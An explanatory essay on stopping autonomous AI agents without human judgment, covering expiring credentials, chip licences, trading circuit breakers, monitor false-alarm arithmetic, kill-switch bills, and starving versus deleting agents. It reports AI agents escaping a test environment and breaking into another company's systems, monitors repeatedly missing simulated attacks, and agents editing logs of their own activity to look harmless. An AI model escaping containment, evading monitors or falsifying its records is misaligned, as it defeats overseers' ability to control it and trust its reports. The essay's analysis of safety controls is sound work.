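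Short-lived credentials also don't stop a neglected agent if software approves every renewal. The shop's forgotten agent could run for years on one-hour keys. The owner could add a longer lease, perhaps one that a person has to renew every month. As with an empty account, the stop is fully non-judicial only if the owner forgets to renew, not if they choose to let the lease lapse.

### Exchanges that cancel orders

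Many financial exchanges can cancel a trading program's open orders when its connection drops, a feature usually called cancel-on-disconnect. The program and the exchange send each other regular heartbeat messages, and the exchange treats a long enough silence as a disconnection. Some exchanges also offer a countdown that cancels the orders if it reaches zero. The program might set it to 60 seconds and reset it every 15.

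Suppose a program has offered to buy 100 shares at $50 and then loses its connection. Bad news cuts the price to $45. If the order is still open, other traders will sell to the program at $50, and it immediately loses 100 × $5 = $500. If the exchange has already cancelled the order, the program loses nothing.

When a trading program goes silent, the exchange cancels its open orders automatically, and no one checks whether the program had a good reason for the silence. The exchange doesn't stop the program or reverse completed trades. Cancelling can even add to the risk. If the program owns shares and its open order was to sell them if the price fell, the cancellation removes that protection.

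### AI agents with a time limit

The Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for building advanced AI safely, would limit agents' running time at two levels. A top-level agent would run for a period of days, after which human operators would decide whether to deploy it again. That agent would delegate most of its tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits, and its own model would determine whether to redeploy them.

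Permission expires automatically at both levels, but a person decides whether to renew it only at the upper level. This division seems sensible, since people who had to review thousands of short tasks would approve most of them unread. But it leaves the lower level only as trustworthy as the top-level agent. The operators could shorten the periods as agents became more dangerous, though this would mean more interruptions and more reviews.

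At OpenAI, human responders apply the reversed default. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, when the company's monitoring flags an agent's behaviour as dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems.

### Chips that need a licence

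Some researchers want to apply the same default to the chips that run AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known proposal, mainly to enforce export controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a security module that would block a chip from operating without an up-to-date licence from its manufacturer or a regulator.

Some commercial hardware already uses operating licences, and leading AI chips contain many of the components needed for them. CNAS warns that these components generally can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. Axios still described the scheme as a proposal in September 2026.

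James Petrie, who works on AI chip security, has designed two licensing systems for these chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes one in which the chip's built-in software would meter its work. Each licence would allow one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, and would carry a serial number so that nobody could use it twice. When the cycles ran out, the chip would halt and check for another licence.

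*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing this single point of control with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each controlling some essential operation. Petrie calls each one a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. He argues that this is needed because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

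When a chip is switched on, a circuit inside it starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. The chip's owner sends this number to whoever authorizes the chip's use, and the authorizer signs a licence for it. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to its allowance. An old licence doesn't work because it contains the wrong number. The circuit deducts one unit for every operation, and at zero it blocks the part of the chip it controls.

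Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts those circuits control. Petrie calculated these figures for a design and doesn't report building or attacking a chip.

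In both of his designs the allowance is technically a budget, because the chip uses it up only by computing. Suppose a licence covers one day at full speed. A chip running at a tenth of that speed could continue for ten days after the authorizer stopped renewing. The authorizer would know how much more computation the chip could do, but not when it would stop.

Shared outages are a problem here too, because a whole data centre could stop if its chips lost contact with the authorizer. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of licences as a backup. Losing every copy of the authorizer's signing keys would be worse, because it would disable the chips permanently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

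Petrie does not specify who would authorize the chips but suggests national regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting governments or international bodies approve or deny each renewal based on the current level of risk, the user's legal status and compliance with safety rules, so people would still decide each case.

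Each licensing decision would apply to a chip and its user, not to a particular agent. One chip can run many agents, so withholding its licence would stop the harmless ones along with the dangerous one. An agent whose program and state were also stored elsewhere could continue on any chip that still had a licence.

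## Can a limit or a monitor be trusted to stop an agent without a person?

A lease expires regardless of what the agent does, but a limit or a monitor has to detect something before it stops the agent. It can therefore miss an agent that should stop, or stop one that was doing nothing wrong. Financial markets have the longest public record of both mistakes. Trading programs are closer to the mobile agents of the 1990s than to today's language-model agents, since most follow fixed procedures. But they act faster than anyone can supervise, and regulators investigate when they fail.

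### Knight Capital's router

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

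The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once included a function called Power Peg, with a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

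In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August seven servers handled orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges however many shares it had already traded. It made four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute that the router ran.

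The counter was itself an automatic limit, and Knight had disabled it by accident seven years earlier. Several other limits could have stopped the router, but they were missing or had gaps:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- Knight had no capital limit for the whole firm that would block new orders. The account in which the unexplained positions piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it had no effect on trading. If the positions grew evenly and all passed through that account, they exceeded its limit in about a second.
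- A limit on prices did exist, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

Knight already knew how to build such stops, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they crossed a profit-and-loss limit.

Knight relied on people to oversee the router. Its main risk display issued no alerts, didn't show what the limits were, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

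An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that morning, starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

It is easy to pick the right limit after an accident, but that limit may do nothing about the next one. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It added controls to that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Crude limits on total exposure work whatever the cause, which is a reason to prefer them.

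### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits the broker has set in advance. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. Knight's risk display didn't satisfy the rule because it reported problems only after the trades had gone through. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

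The European Union's equivalent for trading algorithms is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It is best known for requiring "kill functionality", which means that a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that one decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw them all. A person at the firm must still decide when to cancel, so this is not an automatic stop like cancel-on-disconnect, which needs no decision.

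The same regulation does require an automatic stop elsewhere. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has executed, and the system must disable itself after a preset number until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If Knight had set such a limit on its router, Power Peg would probably have reached it within seconds. The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem. Staff can override a blocked order only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances and with approval from the firm's risk managers.

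### The five-second pause in 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program had a limit, but it was based on an unhelpful measure, trading volume. It aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and began selling them back and forth to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, although the company had earlier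 taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

At 2:45:28 that afternoon, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected the danger of a cascade and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Nobody had to work out which program was at fault, and the mutual fund's program kept selling for about another six minutes as prices rose.

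Other automatic pauses did harm that afternoon. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to consider whether the price data was wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms cut back their trading, and a significant number withdrew altogether. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

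Each firm's pause was sensible by itself, but the CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that while one firm's withdrawal may matter little, many firms withdrawing together can cause a crisis. The exchange's pause applied equally to all traders in the contract and ended automatically, while a firm's pause lasted until somebody felt confident enough to end it. We can't tell from one afternoon how much of the recovery was due to the exchange's five-second pause. Regulators still extended the method to individual shares, with a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes.

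If a shared monitor began flagging ordinary behaviour, thousands of language-model agents would all stop at once, as they would if a shared renewal server failed. People would have to restart the agents in a hurry while deciding whether the alarm was real.

### Monitors that read what an agent is doing

A trading limit checks a price, a quantity or a count, but a language-model agent can do serious damage while all such numbers stay within their limits. The shop's agent, for example, might send the customer list to a stranger on a day when it spends less than usual. Developers therefore also use monitors. A monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags whatever looks dangerous.

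A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is hard to fit within the definition of a non-judicial stop. No person decides the case, but the monitor could treat two agents differently because one had a better reason for the same action. That makes it more like an automated judge than a budget that runs out, and its mistakes are harder to predict than a counter's.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August, OpenAI said it aimed to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In early September, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing these procedures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

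OpenAI still relied on staff and their 30-minute rule at that point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The rule is a good default because doubt leads to a pause, but it works only if half an hour is soon enough. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million.

Half an hour might well have been soon enough in July. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident. If the claim is right, the missing safeguard in July, as at Knight, was an alarm that reached someone with a duty to respond.

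Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic, a rival developer, ran ten trials of its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Chance doesn't explain that many repeated misses. If a monitor had an independent one-in-four chance of catching each attack in each trial, it would miss a given attack all ten times with a probability of 0.75^10, or about 6%, which would be two or three attacks out of 40. Running the same monitor again would therefore add little protection against the attacks it misses, but a limit such as a spending cap or an expiring key might still contain the damage.

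### A thousand false alarms

Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. (These figures are invented, and the 90% looks generous beside Anthropic's results.)

The monitor flags 90% of the 10 dangerous sessions, or 9. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flagged sessions are therefore dangerous. This happens because the base rate, the share of all sessions that are dangerous, is so low that even a tiny error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than real ones. To flag no more harmless sessions than dangerous ones, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless sessions.

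Whether it should stop sessions automatically depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the harm that an automatic stop prevents in a dangerous session, and C the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one. Automatic stops are worth having if

9 × H > 1,000 × C,

that is, if H is more than about 111 times C.

If each mistaken stop is a pause that wastes $5 of somebody's time, the thousand mistakes cost $5,000 in total. The pauses are worth that if a dangerous session would do more than about $556 of harm. If the operator instead deletes every flagged agent, and each mistaken deletion destroys $2,000 of work, the mistakes cost $2 million. A dangerous session would then have to do more than about $222,000 of harm to justify the deletions. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but the operator can automate pauses much sooner than deletions because mistaken pauses are reversible and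 therefore cost little.

The same reasoning applies to how sensitive the monitor should be. Suppose the operator can choose a less sensitive setting that catches only 60% of dangerous sessions but wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones.

| Setting | Dangerous sessions stopped | Harmless sessions stopped | Total cost of mistakes if each costs $5 | Total cost of mistakes if each costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
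| Sensitive | 9 | about 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Strict | 6 | about 100 | $500 | $200,000 |

Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one stops three more dangerous sessions and 900 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if H is more than 300 times C, so H must exceed $1,500 for the pause and $600,000 for the deletion. An operator could sensibly use both settings on one monitor, pausing an agent when suspicion is low and taking actions that are harder to undo only when it is high.

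Three things could change this result. An operator rarely knows how many of its sessions are dangerous, and if there were one in the million instead of ten, H would have to be ten times larger. The dangerous sessions a monitor catches may also be clumsy ones that might have done little harm anyway. A pause costs $5 only if the agent can wait. Pausing the shop's agent delays an order of paper bags, but pausing an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the shop unable to trade.

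### Should a person decide?

People have information that the monitor lacks. If the shop's agent orders ten times its usual number of paper bags in the first week of December, a monitor may flag the order as a fault when the owner knows it is for the Christmas rush. A person can also suspect that the monitor itself is wrong. If it flagged 50,000 sessions in an hour after a software update, an engineer would probably check the update before concluding that 50,000 agents had become dangerous.

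Another argument for involving a person is accountability. A customer whose agent has been stopped by mistake wants somebody who can explain why and put it right, and an automatic rule can't do either. This is a strong reason to have a person available after the stop, but a weaker reason to wait for one before it, because whoever sets a limit can also be held responsible for it. The SEC penalised Knight for failing to set adequate limits, without needing to find an employee who had made a bad decision on the morning of the loss. Requiring somebody's approval also doesn't guarantee that they have thought about it. Under the Market Access Rule, the chief executive has to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss, and neither he nor anyone else had noticed that it said only that the firm had "processes" for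 complying.

The risk of waiting for a person depends on how quickly an agent can do damage. Power Peg could do serious damage in a second. An agent that spends a day looking for a way into another company's systems leaves a person far more time to decide whether to stop it.

Even when there is time for a person to review an alarm, the number of alarms is a problem. If each review takes ten minutes, the 1,009 flagged sessions take about 168 hours, so an operator with a million sessions a day would need 21 people working eight hours each. With only five, it could review 240 cases a day, and the queue would grow by 769 a day. Each paused agent would then wait longer than the one before it, so pauses that caused little disruption at first would gradually cause more.

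Those reviewers would also get tired. With a hundred false alarms for every real one, someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Knight's 97 emails went to people who didn't normally read messages of that kind, and reviewers could learn to ignore alerts in the same way.

Most of this suggests having software stop the agent first and people then decide whether to restart it. OpenAI's responders now investigate for up to 30 minutes while the activity continues. The company could pause the activity at once and give the same people the same 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. In the example, even if all 1,000 mistaken pauses lasted the full half hour, agents would lose 500 hours across a million sessions. The EU's limit on repeated trades already works this way, with an automatic stop and a human restart. The drawback, as the flash crash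 showed, is that people restarting things under pressure can be slow and overcautious. For brief pauses with little at stake, it may be better to let the agent resume automatically unless somebody objects.

A person's judgment seems most valuable when a stop is broad, lasting or hard to undo. The Chicago exchange could safely let software halt all trading in a contract because the halt lasted only five seconds.

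### Laws and bills about AI kill switches

The AI laws and bills that people call "kill switches" mostly require the ability to stop a system, or give somebody the power to order a stop. Their supporters aren't generally asking for software to make that decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar, and should be aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. The article doesn't require a system to stop itself, and it almost certainly wouldn't cover an agent that reorders a shop's paper bags.

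The Act also allows a much broader kind of stop. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 to make a company restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Officials have to decide to use that power, and The Next Web notes that nobody outside the Commission knows whether they have. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the July incident, because OpenAI says it never put the model mainly responsible on the market.

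Two members of the US Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. It would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill was still in a House committee in early September.

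Two bills called the AI Emergency Button Act followed. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to pass one quickly on 16 September, and that the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September. The name suggests that a person would press the button. Neither these bills nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by late September.

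| Rule or bill | What must exist | What sets off the stop | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Limits that block orders | The limit, automatically | In force |
| EU trading rule, kill functionality | Ability to cancel all open orders | A decision by the firm | In force |
| EU trading rule, repeated trades | A count that disables the system | The count, automatically; a person restarts it | In force |
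| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to interrupt a high-risk system | A person overseeing it | Adopted, applies later |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Power to restrict or recall a model | A decision by the Commission | Available since August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to halt the most powerful systems | An order from an official | In House committee |
| AI Emergency Button bills | An emergency way to shut a system down | A person | Not passed |

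The trading rules require automatic triggers and the AI measures don't. One reason may be that traders agree on what to count, while nobody has an equally good number for whether an agent is dangerous. Another is how much a single shutdown can affect. In the earlier example, switching off the model behind all million sessions would stop every dangerous session but also 999,990 harmless ones. To justify that, each dangerous session would have to do about 100,000 times as much harm as a wrong stop does, compared with 111 times for the monitor. ITPro quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warning that suddenly losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight. It makes sense to let a person decide whether to switch off a whole model, provided that isn't the only way to stop a single agent.

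### Products for stopping single agents

Companies can already buy software that stops one agent at a time, but most of it needs an operator to trigger it. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch in 2026. An authorized administrator triggers it, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. It then halts the agent, keeps it from restarting on the machines the administrator has chosen, and bars it from the company's network. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can apply it to anything from a single request to a whole company account.

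At least one available product, Trust3 AI's Agent DOS, can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a preset level. It can also stop an agent on a person's command. A buyer would need to know how often harmless agents score below that level before turning on the automatic mode.

Many companies may have no reliable stop of either kind. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals. Of these, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

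## How does starving an agent differ from deleting it?

Suppose the shop owner no longer wants the stock-ordering agent. The owner could starve it by closing its prepaid account, or delete its program and files from the server. Either way, the agent stops ordering paper bags. But closing the account leaves a dormant agent that somebody could restart, and deleting the files doesn't remove any copy on another server.

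| | Starvation | Explicit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What does it remove? | Something the agent needs, such as money, computing time or model access | The agent's program, its stored state or both |
| Can somebody reverse it? | Usually, by restoring the supply, until the host clears out the unpaid files | Only from a backup |
| How fast is it? | Seconds if somebody cuts a connection, months if a large balance has to run down | Immediate for each copy, after somebody has found it |
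| Must somebody find the agent first? | No, only its supply | Yes, including every copy |
| What evidence survives? | Usually files and logs, but perhaps not working memory | Only what somebody stored elsewhere |
| What does a mistake cost? | An interruption, for this agent and everything else that shares its supply | The agent's work, and whatever depended on it |

Suppose the agent has started sub-agents, so that 20 copies exist on various servers and in backups. If the owner has an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. But if every running copy uses the same model account, closing that account cuts them all off, including those the owner never knew about. If each copy had its own account, the owner would have to find all 20 accounts, and starving the agent would be no easier than deleting it.

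Starvation would still leave 20 sets of files, and anyone could restart an agent by giving it a new key. Deletion can make the stop final, but only if the owner finds every copy, backup and key that would let somebody rebuild the agent or use its access. The owner also has to end the process first, because on most servers deleting a program's file doesn't stop the program if it is already running.

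Closing a shared account also stops every harmless agent that uses it, so it is sensible to give each agent its own key under one master account. The owner can then revoke a single key when it is clear which agent is causing the problem, or close the whole account when it isn't.

### The Xerox worm

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a program that was almost impossible to delete one copy at a time. Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers on a local network. Many were idle at night, and the two researchers wanted to use them all as one large machine.

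Their "worm" consisted of segments running on different computers, which regularly sent each other status reports. If one segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead, and one of them looked for an idle computer, sent it a restart request over the network and then sent it a copy of the program. Killing a single segment would therefore only have caused the worm to replace it.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed as it started and the worm, always short of segments, kept looking for more. They couldn't tell which computers were still running the worm, and some of the computers were in locked rooms.

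The worm's builders had given it an emergency stop. From a separate control program, they sent a special packet over the network to stop every running worm, whatever else it was doing. All of them stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

The packet was an explicit order, but like starvation it reached segments that nobody had located. It probably left no dormant copies on those machines, because the worm ran only in memory and had no code for writing to disk. But it worked only because every surviving segment could still receive and execute the order. If the corruption had damaged that part of the program, the researchers would have had to go from room to room to stop the worm. Sterritt later saw this weakness in any design that relies on an order to self-destruct.

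Starving the worm would have been difficult. It had no account to close, and it ran on idle machines, which it found by sending a query that free machines answered. Cutting the network could have made things worse. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If somebody disconnects the middle, each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement, leaving two worms of two segments each.

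They later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond set limits. The watcher also logged what each segment was doing, which they found invaluable for working out what had gone wrong. After the initial tests, the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

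### Programs that pay for their own storage

On some systems, starvation leads to deletion unless someone intervenes. The Internet Computer, a blockchain network, hosts programs called canisters, which combine code with stored data. Each canister pays for its computing and storage from its own balance of "cycles". It pays for storage continuously, even when idle, according to RareSkills, which publishes training material for blockchain programmers.

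The network makes a canister keep a reserve so that it doesn't run out of cycles without warning. *Topping up a canister*, a tutorial in the network's documentation, describes the freezing threshold, which sets the size of this reserve. The owner sets the threshold as a length of time, 30 days by default, and the network calculates how many cycles the canister would need to keep its data for that long. If the balance falls below that amount, the canister freezes. It accepts no new requests but can still reply to those it has already received.

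Suppose the shop's agent is a canister with $100 worth of cycles, and storage accounts for $1 of its $5 daily cost. Its reserve is 30 days of storage, or $30, so it can spend $70 before it freezes, which takes 14 days. Storage still costs $1 a day after that, so the balance reaches zero 30 days later, on day 44, and the network removes the code and data.

A deposit does less the later it comes:

| Stage | What still exists | What a deposit does |
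|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Code, data and the remaining balance | Lets the canister run again, if it lifts the balance above the reserve |
| Balance at zero | An empty canister with its old identifier | Pays for the empty canister, but doesn't bring back the code or data |
| Explicitly deleted | Nothing | Nothing, because there is no canister to pay into |

On day 24, for example, the shop's agent has $20 left. A deposit of more than $10 would unfreeze it, while $5 would only postpone its removal by five days. After day 44, the owner could reinstall the program from their own copy, but the agent's records would be gone unless the owner had saved those too.

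In *How long for a canister to have wasm removed?*, a discussion on the developers' forum, one contributor recalls that the network keeps an empty canister for about ten years. Another quotes the specification on explicit deletion, which is irreversible. The network discards any cycles left in a deleted canister and never reuses its identifier. By default, starvation gives the owner a month's grace that deletion does not.

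Even a deposit made in time may not get the agent working again. According to *Timers and frozen canisters*, a canister's memory and its list of scheduled tasks survive a freeze, but the network switches off the timer that starts those tasks. The post proposes following every deposit with a call that restarts the timer. Without such a step, the shop's agent could have money again and all its data intact, yet never run its morning price check.

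The reserve can also grow without the owner noticing, because it depends partly on how much memory the canister uses. In *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, a team reports that its software was supposed to add cycles automatically when a canister's balance fell below about one trillion, but the canister froze at about 0.9 trillion and the freeze prevented the top-up. Somebody suggested that the canister had begun to use more memory. In *Cannot delete canisters anymore*, a function for moving cycles out of a canister failed because its programmer had assumed a reserve of 4.1 million cycles, but the network now required about 2.1 billion.

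Another user apparently entered the threshold in cycles, although the network measures it in seconds. According to *Queue + failing heartbeat + stopping canister = death spiral*, the user then couldn't lower it, because the network tried to charge the canister for the request. The network's developers had to prepare a patch. Owners who rely on a freeze as a warning should therefore test that they can unfreeze the agent, and set any automatic top-up to trigger well above the balance at which the agent can no longer act.

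An owner can't reliably get rid of a canister by withholding cycles, because anyone who knows its identifier can add cycles to it and keep it running. An owner who wants to be sure has to stop or delete it.

### Switching off billing

Google Cloud customers can set up a similar stop for ordinary servers, which applies to a whole project (a group of servers, databases and files that a customer manages together). *Disable billing usage with notifications* provides code that compares a project's costs with its budget and disconnects the project from its billing account if costs exceed the budget. Every service in the project then stops, including the free ones, and the owner has to reconnect billing by hand.

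Google warns that cost figures arrive late, so a project can still spend more than its budget. One of Google's two versions of the code also only simulates the cut-off until the owner changes a setting, because a real cut-off is destructive. This is sensible, but if the owner forgets to change the setting, the code will write a log entry without stopping anything.

The greater danger is that an owner who disables billing only to limit spending could also lose the agent's records. Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* warns that after a customer disables billing, "all services stop and all resources are eventually deleted". Google suggests that the customer's code instead shut down the virtual machines but leave stored files alone. Storage charges then continue, but they are usually much smaller than the cost of running the machines.

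Deleting a project may be easier to reverse than disabling its billing. According to Xebia, a technology consultancy, the owner has 30 days to restore a deleted project and most of what was in it. Xebia still prefers disabling billing, which sets no deadline for recovery, but cautions that recovery isn't guaranteed. The shop owner can't tell which stop is safer from the words "disable" and "delete" alone, and needs to know what the host does with the files afterwards, and when.

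### The deletion that froze other people's money

Ethereum, unlike the Internet Computer, charges no rent for storage, so the network never removes a smart contract for non-payment. Until 2024, however, a contract could delete itself with an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT. This erased its code and data from the network's current records and sent any ether it held to a specified address.

In July 2017 Parity Technologies, which made Ethereum software, published a library contract containing code that many of its customers' wallets shared. These wallets required several people to approve a payment. Each wallet held its own money but relied on the library, at a fixed address, for the instructions to move it. Parity had neglected to give the library an owner. On 6 November a user called devops199 claimed ownership and then triggered its SELFDESTRUCT instruction, which the user said was an accident.

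Deleting that one program in effect starved 587 wallets that needed its code to make payments. Together they held about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The wallets still existed, and anyone could see their balances, but nobody could move the money.

Ethereum's history still contained the library's code, but the wallets couldn't use a copy at a different address. In 2018 developers proposed changing Ethereum's rules to restore the code at its original address. Many users objected to rewriting the network's records to rescue one group, and Ethereum never adopted the proposal.

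In March 2024 Ethereum restricted the instruction through a change called EIP-6780. SELFDESTRUCT now deletes a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. Otherwise it sends away the contract's ether and leaves the code and data intact. Ethereum made the change mainly because its developers were planning to reorganise how the network stores its records, which would make it impractical to find and erase all of a contract's data. The new rule would also have prevented the Parity loss, because the library was more than three months old when devops199 deleted it.

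The change also stopped developers from deleting a contract and then publishing different code at the same address, which had been possible since 2019 for contracts set up to allow it. People who had checked the first program might then send money to the second without realising that the code had changed.

The drawback of this safety is that nobody can delete an established Ethereum contract. A developer who may need to stop one has to build in an off switch beforehand, and even that leaves the code in place. This permanence suits a library that hundreds of wallets depend on, but it would suit a runaway agent much less well. For such an agent, the Internet Computer's practice of removing programs that nobody funds seems the better default.

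### Cutting more than one supply

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's process, organisations may need to quickly restrict its network access and break its connection to the model.

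Each of these measures can fail to stop an agent when used alone. A supervising program may restart a stopped process, an agent without its model can still carry out any step it has already received, and an agent without a network connection can still change files on its own server. Using all three prevents most of these problems, and cutting off the model may also halt sub-agents that use the same account.

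None of these methods takes back what the agent has already sent. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that another system keeps processing after the agent has stopped. The article also notes that a company's control over its own AI service doesn't extend to copies of a model that others run independently.

Measures that keep an agent from escaping can also make it harder to starve. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. The strictest allows no outside connections and runs the model inside the agent's sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. An agent there has much less opportunity to do harm, but the operator has no outside connection to cut and must be able to stop the machine itself. At the next strictest level, the agent can reach only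 its model, and cutting that one connection isolates it completely.

### What investigators need

The NCSC also recommends giving every agent its own identity and, where possible, recording what it does in logs that nobody can alter. The identity lets an operator stop one agent without guessing which one was responsible. The logs are needed because an agent's own files may be unreliable, even if stopping the agent preserved them. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced AI for the government, agents edited traces of their earlier activity to look harmless after people had raised the alarm. The test shows why evidence should be kept where agents can't edit it, but not how often ordinary agents would tamper with it, because the institute had switched off safeguards against misuse.

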